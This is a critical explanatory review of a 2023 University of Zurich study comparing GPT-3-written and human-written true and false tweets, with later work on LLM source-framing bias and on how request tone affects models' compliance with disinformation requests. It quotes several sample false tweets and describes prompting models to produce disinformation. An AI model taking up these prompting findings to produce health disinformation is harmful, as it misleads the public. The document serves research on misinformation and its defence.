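# Giovanni Spitale's Study of GPT-3 Disinformation and Human-Written Tweets

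## How the experiment was designed

In *AI model GPT-3 (dis)informs us better than humans*, Spitale, Biller-Andorno and Germani (2023) tested whether people can tell true tweets from false ones, and tweets by people from tweets by GPT-3, OpenAI's text-generating language model. The 697 people who took the online quiz were slightly worse at recognising false tweets when they were written by GPT-3 rather than Twitter users, but better at recognising true ones. They could not tell GPT-3's tweets from those by Twitter users.

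All three authors are biomedical ethicists at the University of Zurich. Giovanni Spitale and Federico Germani, both postdoctoral researchers, led the work, according to the university's announcement, *GPT-3 Informs and Disinforms Us Better*. Nikola Biller-Andorno, a physician and philosopher, directs their institute. Spitale studied philosophy and taught in a high school before turning to bioethics, and he led a project on risk and crisis communication during the pandemic, according to BMJ's short biography, *Giovanni Spitale*.

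Spitale's group was already studying the COVID-19 infodemic, the rapid spread of accurate and false information together. In *Disruptive Technologies and Open Science* (2024), Spitale, Germani and Biller-Andorno describe an earlier project on Telegram groups that opposed Italy's COVID-19 certificate, and then their move to GPT-3. In one early prompt, they asked the model for a convincing text on why evolution is a hoax. The reasons it gave included the old question of why there are still apes.

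OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020. The model takes a written instruction, called a prompt, and produces text that is statistically likely to follow it, based on the web pages, books and encyclopaedia articles it was trained on. In an early test, people trying to tell 500-word GPT-3 articles from human ones were right 52% of the time, barely better than guessing. Newer models have long since replaced GPT-3, and OpenAI set 4 January 2024 as the date for withdrawing its models of that generation. Spitale and colleagues also do not name the version they used, so nobody can repeat their tweet generation exactly.

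### What counted as disinformation

The 2023 experiment counted any false, partly false or misleading content as disinformation, whatever the purpose behind it. A tweet that made several claims counted as false if one of them was wrong. Researchers usually define disinformation more narrowly, as false or misleading content that someone spreads in order to deceive or manipulate, and use misinformation for false content that someone passes on without meaning to deceive. *Emotional prompting amplifies disinformation generation in AI large language models* (Vinay, Spitale and colleagues, 2025), a later study by the same group, describes this distinction but doesn't use it in its measurements either.

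The study counts false tweets as "disinformation" regardless of intent. This is a practical choice, because nobody can tell a stranger's intent from a single tweet, and the authors do not think GPT-3 has intentions at all. The "disinformation" from Twitter can therefore include posts by people who sincerely believed what they wrote, and the word in the paper's title does not imply organised deception.

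### From 14 topics to 220 tweets

In the preprint of the article, which has the same title, Spitale, Biller-Andorno and Germani (2023) list 14 candidate topics on which false claims circulate. They hoped to find 50 real tweets on each. For three topics (Bill Gates and population control, "inferior human races", and moral AI) they ended up with ten tweets at most, and they dropped them. Eleven topics remained:

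- the flat Earth
- evolution
- climate change
- the safety of vaccines
- the supposed link between vaccines and autism
- the safety of masks
- COVID-19 in general
- the claim that COVID-19 is the same as influenza
- the supposed link between 5G technology and COVID-19
- antibiotics as a treatment for viral infections
- homeopathy as a treatment for cancer

A short program prompted GPT-3 for ten true and ten false tweets on each topic. One prompt read "Write a tweet to explain why climate change is real". The authors adjusted the model's settings by trial and error until the output resembled social media posts, and they removed unfinished sentences cut off by the length limit. The quality of the false tweets varied. One listed toxins that vaccines supposedly contain, and another read "The earth is flat because it's easier to draw that way!" The authors call tweets from GPT-3 "synthetic" and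 tweets from Twitter "organic".

Spitale and his colleagues used Twitter's advanced search to collect 529 organic tweets across the eleven topics. They assumed that people had written all of them, but acknowledge that software may have produced a few.

Spitale and Germani then read the tweets independently and labelled each one true or false according to current scientific knowledge. They checked GPT-3's tweets too, because the model sometimes produced an accurate tweet when asked for a false one. They kept only tweets on which they agreed and left out debatable cases. For each topic they chose five organic true tweets, five organic false, five synthetic true and five synthetic false, for a total of 20 tweets per topic and 220 overall, 55 of each type.

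Only two people labelled the tweets, and both had also designed the study. They do not report being blinded to which tweets came from GPT-3. They also give no rule for choosing five tweets when more than five qualified, which left them some latitude, especially with the organic tweets, of which they used 110 out of 529. The labels are hard to dispute for most topics, but masks are an exception. Two nearly identical tweets warn that a mask may give its wearer "a false sense of security" and so get in the way of other precautions. The authors labelled both as disinformation, but a reasonable reader might call them a debatable prediction about behaviour.

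The reported counts of successful requests are also too low for some topics. The quiz needed five false synthetic tweets on every topic, and Spitale and colleagues write that they used only tweets that matched the request. But the preprint's supplement lists three successful requests out of ten for vaccines and autism, and three out of four for COVID-19 and influenza, which leaves two tweets unaccounted for on each of these topics. Their list for true tweets has only ten entries for eleven topics. Subtracting those entries from the stated total of 99 successes in 101 requests leaves three out of three for the missing topic, again fewer than five.

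The authors may have made further requests and left them out of the tally, or they may have miscounted; they do not explain the discrepancy in either version of the paper. They deposited the prompts, the model's output and the final 220 tweets in a public repository on the Open Science Framework, a site for sharing research materials, and a count of those files should settle the question. The discrepancy probably does not affect the main result. To shift the average for the 55 false synthetic tweets by 0.03, about the size of the difference the authors were looking for, participants would have to have scored about 0.4 higher or lower on the four unexplained tweets than on the rest.

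### The quiz

The authors turned each tweet into an image that looked like a screenshot from Twitter, with an invented name and handle such as "John S." and @john_s. Participants could not look up a real account or use earlier posts or a profile picture to judge the tweet.

The researchers recruited participants through Facebook advertisements in October and November 2022, just before ChatGPT made this kind of text widely familiar. A pilot in early October had drawn too many women and too few people under 55, so they aimed later advertisements at particular ages and sexes in the United States, Britain, Australia, New Zealand and Canada. The ten campaigns cost €492.24. Women still outnumbered men in the final sample, people between 42 and 76 were heavily represented, and most participants had a bachelor's degree. The researchers did not claim that the sample was representative. The pilot's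 advertisement had invited people to test whether they could tell machine text from human text and accurate information from misinformation, which probably attracted people who enjoy such tests.

Every participant saw one tweet from each topic, drawn at random from that topic's 20, with the topics in random order. For each tweet, they judged whether it was accurate or misinformation and whether a real person or an AI had written it. Before and after the tweets, they rated from 1 to 5 how easy they found each task. The researchers promised participants their scores at the end, and they credit this game-like format with keeping the dropout rate low.

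They received 869 responses. They removed 157 incomplete ones and another 15 from people who had finished in under 170.5 seconds, which they had worked out to be the least time anyone would need to read and answer everything. That left 697. (A figure caption in the published article gives 615 in place of 15, evidently a misprint.)

The 697 participants each judged 11 tweets, giving 7,667 judgements on each of the two questions. That is about 35 judgements for each of the 220 tweets, and a little over 1,900 for each of the four types. Participants saw fewer than three tweets of any one type on average, and by chance about 4 in 100 would have seen none of a given type. One person's score on false synthetic tweets, for example, is therefore very coarse, and the results depend on averages over hundreds of people.

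### The hypothesis and the sample size

Spitale and colleagues preregistered the study by publicly filing their plan before they began collecting data. This makes it harder for researchers to find a striking difference in their results and claim afterwards that they had expected it. The study's primary hypothesis was that false content is more credible when it comes from a machine than from a person. The four secondary hypotheses were that accurate content from a machine is also more credible, that people can tell the two sources apart, that participants would become more confident in spotting disinformation over the quiz, and that they would become more confident in spotting machine text. In the pilot, however, confidence in spotting machine text had fallen from 2.70 to 1.75.

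The pilot also indicated how small the main effect might be. The authors measured credibility by a disinformation recognition score, the share of tweets, from 0 to 1, that participants correctly judged accurate or false. In the pilot it was 0.86 for false synthetic tweets and 0.89 for false organic ones. Detecting a gap of 0.03 takes a lot of data, and the authors used a power calculation to find out how much. They wanted an 80% chance of detecting the gap if it was real, with a 5% risk of reporting one that was not, and they put the standard deviation of the scores at 0.25. The textbook formula for the number of observations in each group is then approximately

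n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25² / 0.03² ≈ 1,090

where 1.96 and 0.84 are the values of the normal distribution that correspond to the 5% risk and the 80% chance. Two groups make about 2,180, and the authors' own figure is 2,181 judgements of false tweets. The pilot had yielded 1,348 such judgements from 277 people, so they scaled up and set a minimum of 449 participants. They ended with half as many again.

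That calculation somewhat underestimates the number of judgements needed. Its standard deviation of 0.25 suits a participant's average over a few tweets, but single answers vary more because they can only be right or wrong. At success rates of 0.86 and 0.89, their standard deviations are about 0.35 and 0.31, which raises the requirement to roughly 3,800 judgements. The full study had around 3,830 judgements of false tweets, just about enough to meet it.

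Another weakness is that everyone judged the same 110 false tweets. Adding participants shows more clearly how people respond to those tweets, but the hypothesis is about false tweets from GPT-3 and from people in general, so the number of tweets matters too.

### Twitter users as the comparison

The humans in the paper's title are Twitter users whose tweets were found through a search. The experiment can therefore test whether a short prompt to GPT-3 yields tweets as believable as those that ordinary users post on the same subject. This comparison is relevant to concerns about automated accounts. Spitale and colleagues chose Twitter partly because programs can post there without supervision, and they cite an estimate that bots made up about 5% of its users but produced 20 to 29% of its content.

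The researchers did not knowingly include tweets by professional propagandists or health agencies in the sample. A skilled propagandist may well do better than a random user, and possibly better than GPT-3. The researchers acknowledge the lack of health agency tweets and suggest comparing synthetic tweets with those from recognised public health institutions. They would need that comparison before anyone acted on their idea of having GPT-3 draft health campaigns.

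The comparison between GPT-3 and ordinary Twitter users was uneven because they had different tasks. The researchers asked GPT-3 for a tweet on one set claim, and their published example prompt asks it to explain why the claim is true. Twitter users had no such instructions and might have been answering someone, telling a story or being sarcastic. One of the accurate tweets in the quiz opens with "Thanks" and tells of a stepmother who died of cancer after trusting homeopathy. It reads like part of a conversation, and participants often mistook it for disinformation. A difference in scores could therefore come from the task as much as from the writer. Paying people to write tweets to the same prompts would have separated the two effects.

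Participants saw the tweets without their surroundings, and it is hard to guess how this affected the results. On Twitter, a suspicious profile might give a false post away, and a friend's name might make it more convincing. Participants also had to judge whether a tweet was true eleven times in a row, which people scrolling through a feed don't usually do. Germani similarly told the journalist Dolan (2023), for *Artificial intelligence can seem more human than actual humans on social media*, that this was a controlled experiment and that finding out how AI-written posts affect what people do would take larger studies on the platforms themselves.

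## What participants judged true, and what they took for human writing

Participants were good at telling true tweets from false ones, judging about 84% correctly. Spitale and colleagues report a disinformation recognition score for each of the four types of tweet. The score is the share of answers that correctly called true tweets accurate or false tweets inaccurate, so a score of 0.92 for false tweets means that 8% of answers wrongly called them accurate.

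| Type of tweet | Recognition score | Judged accurate | Average time to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organic false | 0.92 | 8% | 23.28 s |
| Synthetic false | 0.89 | 11% | 19.87 s |
| Synthetic true | 0.84 | 84% | 21.02 s |
| Organic true | 0.72 | 72% | 29.14 s |

Participants believed GPT-3's tweets more often than Twitter users' tweets, whether the tweets were true or false. They believed 84% of GPT-3's true tweets and 72% of Twitter users' (P < 0.0001), and 11% and 8% of the false ones (P = 0.0032), where P is the chance of a gap at least that large if there were really none. The gap was also larger for true tweets when measured in odds, which treat high and low percentages alike. The odds of a participant believing a true tweet were twice as high for GPT-3's as for Twitter users' (about 5.3 against 2.6), while for false tweets they were about 40% higher. The relative increase in the percentage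 believed was larger for false tweets (about three eighths, against a sixth for true ones), but a small percentage needs only a small change to produce a large relative increase.

Participants also told true tweets from false ones better when GPT-3 had written them, scoring 0.87 against 0.82 for Twitter users' tweets. This result depends on the share of tweets that were true, which was half in the quiz. At the rates in the table, readers would judge GPT-3's tweets correctly more often than Twitter users' only if more than one tweet in five was true. A propagandist would presumably send out only false tweets, and readers would then judge GPT-3's correctly less often.

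Participants were generally too suspicious. They called only 44% of the tweets accurate, although half were, and they recognised false tweets (0.91) more often than true ones (0.78). Taking a quiz about misinformation probably put them on their guard. The preprint's supplement lists three true tweets that more than three quarters of the people who saw them judged false. One reads, in full, "Vaccines are safe and effective". Another explains the idea behind homeopathy and adds that it has no scientific basis. Some participants may have been judging homeopathy instead of the tweet.

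Better-educated participants scored higher, and those aged 42 to 57 did slightly better than those aged 58 to 76. Both effects were small.

### Why GPT-3's tweets were quicker to judge

Participants spent an average of 20.44 seconds on each tweet from GPT-3 and 26.21 seconds on each one from a Twitter user, although the four types of tweet were about equally long. They spent the most time on true tweets from Twitter users, but got those wrong more often than any other type. The authors present these as times for judging accuracy, but the times probably also include answering the question about authorship. The authors thought the whole quiz would take at least 170.5 seconds, which is less than 16 seconds per tweet for answering both questions.

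Spitale and colleagues suggest that GPT-3 may write text that is easier to read and understand, but they did not measure readability or ask participants about it. Clearer writing would explain why participants answered faster and recognized true tweets better, but it doesn't obviously explain why they believed more of the false ones, since a clearly written false claim should be easier to reject.

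Spitale had a hunch that could explain both results. In Fast Company Middle East's *People believe GPT-3-created disinformation more readily than human-generated disinformation*, he points out that GPT-3's tweets nearly always have the same argumentative structure, whether they are true or false. A false tweet could therefore be more believable because it is structured like a true one. The study did not test this, and the results could also be due to GPT-3 and the Twitter users having different tasks.

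### The three-point gap between false tweets

The study's primary hypothesis depends on a difference of about 60 answers. Participants made a little over 1,900 judgements of each type of tweet, and they believed false tweets roughly 210 times (11%) when GPT-3 wrote them and 150 times (8%) when Twitter users did.

The P value of 0.0032 comes from comparing participants' scores, so it indicates that another 697 people judging the same tweets would probably show a similar gap. The comparison doesn't test whether the gap would hold for 55 other false tweets from GPT-3 and 55 others from Twitter.

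Psychologists have known about this problem for decades. In a paper on measures of implicit attitudes, Wolsiefer explains that an analysis which ignores the variation between stimuli (here, the tweets) supports conclusions about new participants only if they see the same stimuli. Judd, Westfall and Kenny, in *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (2012), complain that researchers seldom account for the sampling of stimuli, despite numerous warnings. The pilot also found a gap of 0.03 between the two kinds of false tweet, but it seems to have used the same tweets. If so, the agreement shows only that two groups of people reacted to them in the same way.

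The preprint's supplement includes a tweet-level analysis, which averages the answers for each tweet before comparing tweets. Organic false tweets still had the highest scores and organic true tweets the lowest. However, the overall difference between GPT-3's tweets and Twitter users' tweets was no longer significant, although in the main analysis (0.87 against 0.82) it had a P value below 0.0001. Spitale and colleagues call the two sets of results "comparable", which somewhat overstates their similarity. Their written summary of the tweet-level analysis gives no result for the comparison between the two kinds of false tweet.

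The breakdown by topic gives more reason to doubt that GPT-3 is generally better at writing believable falsehoods. If it were, participants should have had more trouble with its false tweets on most topics. Instead, they recognised GPT-3's false tweets better than any other type on six of the eleven: climate change, evolution, COVID-19 in general, vaccines and autism, the flat Earth, and 5G. On masks and on antibiotics, they recognised them worse than any other type. Each topic had only five tweets of each type, so the result for any single topic is weak evidence, but a split of six against five is about what one would expect if it made no difference whether GPT-3 or a person wrote the tweets.

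The 12-point gap between true tweets from GPT-3 and those from Twitter users is better supported. It is four times as large as the gap between false tweets, and on nearly all topics other than masks and antibiotics, participants found true tweets from Twitter users the hardest type to judge.

### The two mask tweets

Two nearly identical false tweets warn that masks give "a false sense of security". More than 75% of the participants who saw them judged them accurate, compared with about 10% for false tweets in general. The supplement's list of the false tweets that participants most often believed contains only these two.

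The supplement doesn't list who wrote these two tweets. GPT-3 probably wrote both, since running one prompt ten times is likely to produce near-identical sentences. Also, on masks, participants recognised false tweets from Twitter users better than any other type. That would be very unlikely if both of these tweets had come from Twitter. The list of tweets in the study's public repository should show who wrote them.

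If GPT-3 did write both, they account for most of the gap. Each has a recognition score of at most 0.25, and without them the average for GPT-3's other 53 false tweets is at least

(55 × 0.89 − 2 × 0.25) / 53 ≈ 0.91

against 0.92 for Twitter users. Before rounding, the gap shrinks from 0.03 to about 0.006. This is a calculation from the published averages, and the raw data would give a more exact figure.

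The two tweets also allow a rough test of the gap at tweet level, regardless of who wrote them. If all the other false tweets had exactly the average score for their type, which is the most favourable case for finding a difference, the two outliers alone would give the gap a standard error (the typical size of a chance fluctuation) of about 0.017. To be significant at the usual 5% level, a gap has to be nearly twice its standard error, or about 0.033 here, so a gap of 0.03 falls just short. The published averages are rounded, so the exact gap may differ slightly from 0.03, but the other 108 false tweets certainly varied too, which makes the standard error larger.

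It is also doubtful whether the two tweets should count as false. Early in the pandemic, the World Health Organization gave nearly the same warning. In guidance quoted by The Independent, it said that wearing masks in public "may create a false sense of security" and lead people to neglect measures such as hand hygiene. Many participants may have remembered official advice.

The label is also defensible. Eleni Mantzari and colleagues reviewed the research in the BMJ in July 2020 and found that masks did not seem to make people careless about other precautions. Medical Xpress' *Existing evidence suggests face coverings do not lead to false sense* (2020) quotes their view that risk compensation, the theory that people who feel protected take more risks, is a "dead horse" that "now needs burying". But the University of Cambridge acknowledges in its press release, published in Lab Manager as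 *Do Face Coverings Lead to a False Sense of Security?*, that their evidence was limited. And the tweets only warn that a mask "may" make people careless. Spitale and Germani had meant to leave out debatable cases, and these two tweets look debatable.

Pretesting the tweets might have caught the problem. *A Practical Guide to Doing Behavioral Research on Fake News and Misinformation* recommends pretesting materials because the choice of items can strongly affect a study's outcome, and researchers' own biases can easily influence that choice. The pilot could have served as a pretest, since it produced 1,348 judgements of false tweets, or about 12 for each of 110 tweets, which is enough to notice a false tweet that most people believed.

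Using more tweets would also help, though Data Colada, a blog on research methods, argues that researchers have paid too much attention to the number of stimuli and too little to how they choose them. On this view, researchers should make sure that the stimuli have their effect for the reason given in the hypothesis. The mask tweets fail that test, whether GPT-3 or a person wrote them. People probably believed them because the claim was familiar and plausible, and a person could have made it just as convincingly.

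### Do small differences matter at scale?

Spitale and colleagues acknowledge that their large sample made small differences highly statistically significant, and advise caution about the size of the effects. They still consider the differences meaningful, because so much information circulates that even a small difference in effectiveness could substantially affect public health. They add that more capable models could widen the gap.

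If a million people each read one false tweet, a difference of 3 percentage points means 30,000 more believers, but only if that difference applies to GPT-3's false tweets in general. A large audience does not make that more likely. If the gap comes mainly from two sentences about masks, little of it would apply to other false tweets.

Even at face value, the gap matters less than the number of tweets. At rates of 8% for Twitter users and 11% for GPT-3, eleven false tweets from Twitter users would convince as many people as eight from GPT-3, if each tweet had the same number of readers. A program can write thousands of tweets for very little money, which would easily outweigh that difference even if its tweets were slightly less convincing than people's.

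### Who participants thought had written the tweets

Participants had an average AI recognition score of 0.50, no better than chance. Scores differed by type of tweet: 0.67 for organic true tweets, 0.60 for organic false, 0.40 for synthetic false and 0.34 for synthetic true. The authors conclude that people recognise the origin of a tweet better when a Twitter user wrote it.

That conclusion is misleading, because the difference comes from participants' habit of answering "human". They gave that answer for 67% of true tweets from Twitter users, 66% of true tweets from GPT-3, and 60% of false tweets from either source. The average was about 63% for each source. This habit raises scores on tweets by people and lowers them on tweets by GPT-3. A participant who answered "human" every time would score 1 on the first kind and 0 on the second, even with no ability to tell them apart. Spitale and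 colleagues note that participants tended to classify both kinds as human, and they rightly take this as a sign that GPT-3 can imitate human writing.

Participants suspected a machine somewhat more often when a tweet was false, and equally so for tweets written by people and by GPT-3. The paper reports that they scored 0.50 at identifying the author on both true and false tweets, and concludes that a tweet's accuracy made no difference to this ability. These scores hide the effect on people's answers, because calling more true tweets human raises the score on human-written tweets and lowers it on GPT-3's by about the same amount.

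This null result is more precise than the result for false tweets. Participants made about 3,800 judgements each of human-written and GPT-3 tweets, so a difference of more than about 2 percentage points in how often they answered "human" would probably have shown up. The result still applies only to these 220 tweets, and to short texts shown without a profile or earlier posts.

Germani told Dolan in an interview that the study's most surprising discovery was that participants were often more likely to take AI-written information for human writing than information from an actual person. The full study's averages do not support this, as the figures for AI-written and human-written tweets are within a point of each other, for both true and false tweets. The pilot results did point in that direction. In the preprint, Spitale and colleagues give pilot scores of 0.315 for synthetic tweets and 0.59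 for organic ones, meaning that participants answered "human" for about 69% of GPT-3's tweets and 59% of Twitter users' tweets.

The study's supplement lists 15 GPT-3 tweets that more than three quarters of participants took for human writing. Twelve are true, and the three false ones include a joke about a flat Earth being easier to draw. Only one tweet from a Twitter user was mistaken for machine writing by as large a share. It claimed that "the goodness of homeopath" can fight fatal cancers, and its clumsy English may have made participants think of a computer. The imbalance arose partly because participants usually answered "human".

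Participants aged 18 to 41 were slightly better than those aged 16 or 17, or over 41, at telling whether a person or GPT-3 had written a tweet.

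## What the authors proposed, and their later research

Spitale and colleagues propose that GPT-3 draft public information from carefully written prompts and that trained people check it. Health authorities usually expect the opposite, with people writing the information and AI helping to check it. The researchers have public health emergencies in mind, when authorities must inform many people quickly.

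### GPT-3 as writer and judge

The argument for having GPT-3 write health campaign messages is based on the finding that participants believed its true tweets more often than true tweets written by Twitter users. But the quiz measured only belief, and health campaigns are usually meant to get people to do something, such as get vaccinated.

Spitale and colleagues based their case for human checkers on a second test, in which they asked GPT-3 whether the tweets in the quiz were accurate. It correctly judged 89% of the false tweets and 64% of the true ones, compared with 90% and 78% for the participants. Both were more likely to call a true tweet false than a false tweet true, and the difference was larger for GPT-3. GPT-3 also failed to distinguish its own tweets from those of Twitter users.

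It is unclear which tweets this comparison covers. The article's main text implies all 220, but a figure caption mentions only the organic ones. In the preprint, Spitale and colleagues compared the same GPT-3 scores with human scores of 92% and 72%, which are the participants' results for organic tweets alone. If the caption is right, the gap on true tweets is 8 points instead of 14, and it is based on only 55 tweets. GPT-3 would have judged 35 of them correctly. That score has a standard error of about 6 points, so the gap could easily be due to chance.

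Even a 14-point gap would matter little for checking health messages, because a checker's main job is to catch false ones, and GPT-3 did that about as well as the participants. Suppose GPT-3 writes 1,000 drafts and 20 are false, which is roughly the rate at which it produced false tweets when asked for true ones. At the rates in the published article, people and GPT-3 would each miss about two of the 20. People would also wrongly reject about 216 of the 980 true drafts, and GPT-3 about 353, but replacing them would cost almost nothing. A better argument for human checkers is that GPT-3 might overlook the kinds of mistake it makes itself, but the study did not test this.

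The study also didn't test trained checkers. Spitale and colleagues suggest that trained checkers may do much better than GPT-3, since untrained participants already did somewhat better. That is plausible, but an agency would want to know how many false messages its checkers miss, and the quiz can't provide that figure.

GPT-3's scores also don't show how well current models judge accuracy. In *The Dual Nature of AI in Information Dissemination*, Germani, Spitale and Biller-Andorno (2024) still use them to argue that trained fact-checkers may outperform AI, but concede that newer models may be more capable. They add that even accurate AI fact-checks may not help readers. In another team's experiment, such checks did not make people better at telling true headlines from false ones, and could reduce belief in accurate news.

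### How a named author changes a model's rating

Two of the authors, Germani and Spitale, later tested newer models as judges in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (2025). They used OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, xAI's Grok 2 and a model from the French company Mistral. *Science Advances* published the study in November 2025, but the figures below come from the May 2025 preprint.

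The four models each wrote 50 short statements on each of 24 contested topics, such as lockdowns, healthcare systems and Taiwan's sovereignty, for a total of 4,800 statements. Each model then rated how far it agreed with every statement, from 0 to 100%, under ten conditions. In one condition, the prompt named no author. In the others, it attributed the statement to a person, to a person from China, France or the United States, to an AI model, or to one of the four models by name. Most of these attributions were false. The models gave 192,000 ratings in total.

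When the prompt named no author, average agreement was above 90% for every pair of writing and rating models. Germani and Spitale conclude that talk of models with rival national ideologies is premature. The high agreement is less surprising than it sounds, because the models wrote the statements themselves and may well write moderate ones when asked about a contested topic. There were also exceptions, such as DeepSeek's average agreement of only 56% with Grok's statements on Taiwan.

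Attributing a statement to "a person from China" lowered agreement in all four models. The effect was strongest in DeepSeek, a Chinese model. Its agreement fell by 6 points on average across all topics and by 24 points on international politics. On that topic, Grok 2's agreement fell by 14 points, Mistral's by 5 (not statistically significant) and o3-mini's by 3.

These averages combine topics with very different results. International politics consisted of Taiwan and the wars in Ukraine and Gaza. DeepSeek's agreement fell by 23 points on Ukraine and rose by 1 on Gaza, so an average fall of 24 implies a fall of about 51 on Taiwan. The University of Zurich's announcement, *AI Evaluates Texts Without Bias*, gives a fall of "up to 75 percent" on topics like Taiwan, which presumably refers to a narrower comparison. Germani and Spitale saw no such effect on environmental topics.

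The rating of a single statement could change sharply depending on its stated author. DeepSeek gave a statement supporting Taiwan's independence 85% when it was attributed to "a person" and 0% when it was attributed to "a person from China". Grok 2 gave a statement supporting universal public healthcare 95% when it was attributed to "a person" and 0% when it was attributed to "a person from the USA".

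Germani and Spitale think the models assume that people share their government's position and mark down statements that don't fit, rather than being hostile towards Chinese people. DeepSeek's written explanations support this, since they include the objection that a Chinese person would be expected to accept the One-China principle. If so, the models may have been rating how well a statement suits its supposed author instead of answering the intended question, and a clearer instruction might remove much of the effect. The statements were also mostly opinions with no correct answer, so unlike the 2023 test of GPT-3, this study does not measure how well models recognise falsehoods.

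Spitale says in the announcement that the models' lower agreement with texts attributed to AI suggests "a built-in distrust of machine-generated content". The evidence for this is slight. Compared with naming no author, the AI label lowered agreement by 0.9 points in Mistral, 0.5 in DeepSeek and 0.3 in Grok 2. The label "a person" also lowered agreement slightly in those three models, and either label raised it slightly in o3-mini.

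The announcement's advice is to use language models as "useful assistants, but never judges". That matches the 2023 proposal, but this study had no human raters, so it can't show that people would be fairer. Psychologists have known for decades that the supposed source of a message affects how people judge it. Anyone who uses a model to check health messages can avoid the problem by not telling it who wrote them. The University of Zurich also suggests asking the model with and without the source, or consulting a second model, though a second model would help little with a bias that all four models share.

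### Training data and requests for false tweets

Spitale and colleagues also want developers to verify the information in their training data and allow independent scrutiny of where it came from. They base this on GPT-3's obedience rate, the share of their requests that it fulfilled. GPT-3 fulfilled 99 of 101 requests for true tweets, but only 80 of 102 requests for false ones. It fulfilled three of ten requests for false tweets about vaccines and autism.

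The authors propose that GPT-3's output reflects its training text, which probably contains more material debunking the link between vaccines and autism than debunking other false claims. This is a conjecture, since they did not count such material and OpenAI has not published the dataset.

Chance is unlikely to explain the low figure. GPT-3 fulfilled 77 of 92 requests (84%) on the other ten topics, and at that rate only about 2 in 10,000 sets of ten requests would have three or fewer successes. But the authors' program used the same prompt for all ten tweets, so the prompt's wording could be responsible.

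Another possibility is later training. After a model has learned from web pages and books, developers train it further on examples of good answers and on people's ratings of its output. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* (2025), by another team, cites GPT-3's obedience rates and describes refusal as a behaviour that models learn during this later training. Spitale and colleagues don't name the version of GPT-3 they used, so it is hard to know how much of this training it had received.

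The group's later work suggests that the amount of debunking material in a model's training data doesn't fully explain whether it complies with requests for disinformation. Vinay and colleagues collected 19,800 posts from four OpenAI models on the topics of the 2023 study. They found that the tone of a request affected how often a model produced disinformation, and that newer models generally complied more often. Changing the tone of a request doesn't change the training data, so something else must also affect compliance.

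Even verified training data might not prevent disinformation. A model trained only on accurate information can still write a false tweet on request, because it only has to contradict that information. Verification would do more to prevent unrequested errors. If the authors' conjecture is right, developers should also avoid removing debunking articles, which repeat false claims to refute them.

Someone would also have to decide what is accurate. Spitale and Germani had only a few hundred tweets to label, and still included two doubtful ones about masks. A training dataset would contain far more such cases. Germani and colleagues acknowledge that fact-checkers can be biased and that people with vested interests can abuse the label "disinformation".

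The case for openness is stronger, partly because researchers could use the data to test the conjecture. Germani and colleagues ask companies to release their training datasets, regardless of size, so that outsiders can look for bias and hold developers accountable. They still describe training data as the likely reason GPT-3 resisted requests for disinformation about vaccines and autism. In their 2025 study, Germani and Spitale consider both kinds of explanation for the effect of a named author. The models may have learned it from text, or later training may have rewarded them for appearing politically sensitive. Germani and Spitale again call for open training data, but to investigate the second explanation, researchers would need the examples and ratings from the later training as well as the web text.

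The authors' calls for regulation vary in strength. In the 2023 article, they write that regulating training data will be crucial if the technology turns out to spread disinformation and worsen public health. In its press release about the study, the University of Zurich quotes Biller-Andorno on the "critical importance of proactive regulation", which would mean regulating before there is evidence of such harm.

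### Restricted access and open science

Spitale and colleagues write that, until there are efficient ways to identify disinformation, it might be necessary to license text generators only to trusted users, such as research institutions, or to limit what the generators can be used for. They don't specify how good detection would have to become. Participants in the quiz already recognised about 90% of the false tweets. They couldn't tell whether a person or GPT-3 had written a tweet, but that is a separate problem from identifying disinformation, since either can write true or false tweets.

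Licensing also works only while a few companies control the models. In their 2024 article on open science, Spitale and colleagues note that developers were already releasing models openly and others were adapting them into many versions. Anyone can now download a model far more capable than GPT-3. Germani and colleagues acknowledge that rules for commercial services are useless against people who run their own models.

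For those services, they propose a milder restriction. Users would confirm their identity with a phone number, an identity document or a social media account, but remain anonymous while using the service. This would mainly hinder bots that produce disinformation in bulk. The authors also suggest giving ethics and policy time to catch up, if necessary by slowing or even halting the development of more capable models.

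Restricting access is an awkward proposal for researchers who call themselves open science ambassadors. They preregister their studies and publish their data and code, including the program that generated GPT-3's false tweets. In the 2024 article, they worry that someone could connect that program to a Twitter bot to spread falsehoods automatically, and they ask whether such tools should be public.

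They argue that openness is valuable only as a means to other ends. They would allow open research on disruptive technologies (those that spread easily and change a field in unpredictable ways) only if it is compatible with the survival of humanity, improves the human condition, and makes technology and knowledge more democratic. Benefits under one condition cannot make up for failing another. Ethics boards could assess a project against these conditions before its results are released. Funders could still pay for research that fails, but its results should not be shared openly.

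The condition about democracy fits poorly with the 2023 proposal. Spitale and colleagues warn that the benefits of new technology are unfairly concentrated when only a select few have access to it, and licensing GPT-3 to trusted institutions would restrict access in this way. Publishing research about the restricted models would not be enough to meet the condition, which covers technology as well as knowledge. They also rule out weighing one condition against another, which makes the framework hard to apply to their own work. A study of machine-written disinformation can help both the people who fight it and the people who produce it, and deciding whether to publish means weighing the two.

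In practice, they have continued to publish openly. Vinay and colleagues write that they knew they had "effectively open-sourced a manual for producing disinformation". They defend this by comparing academics to white-hat hackers, who break into computer systems to expose flaws so the owners can fix them. The case for publishing the 2023 program is strong, because it did little more than send prompts to GPT-3 and save the answers. Keeping it secret would have stopped hardly anyone, and the published tweets let others check the study. The comparison with hackers is weaker for findings about what makes models comply, because developers can't repair copies that people have already downloaded.

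Germani and colleagues place most hope in teaching people to evaluate information, which works no matter who runs the model. They admit that nobody has yet established how best to teach it. The University of Zurich page *Information, Technology & Experimental Ethics Lab (ITE)* lists publications from the research group that Germani and Spitale direct. One is a 2025 study that found a strong association between critical thinking skills and the ability to recognise misinformation, though an association can't establish that teaching those skills would help. The page also lists April 2025 guidance from the World Health Organization on the ethics of social listening, which means monitoring public conversations to learn what people believe and worry about during an emergency.

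### Confidence and resignation theory

Before and after the quiz, participants rated how easy it was to recognise disinformation and AI text, from 1 (very difficult) to 5 (very easy). The average rating for disinformation rose from 3.05 to 3.49, while the average for AI text fell from 2.69 (given once in the article's main text as 2.79) to 1.70. Spitale and colleagues had expected both to rise.

The authors attribute the rise in confidence to inoculation, the theory that people who examine disinformation critically become better at resisting it. But they measured confidence, not whether participants improved. The quiz also gave no feedback before the second rating, so participants could not learn from their mistakes. Participants may have found the task easier than expected, since they judged about 84% of the tweets correctly.

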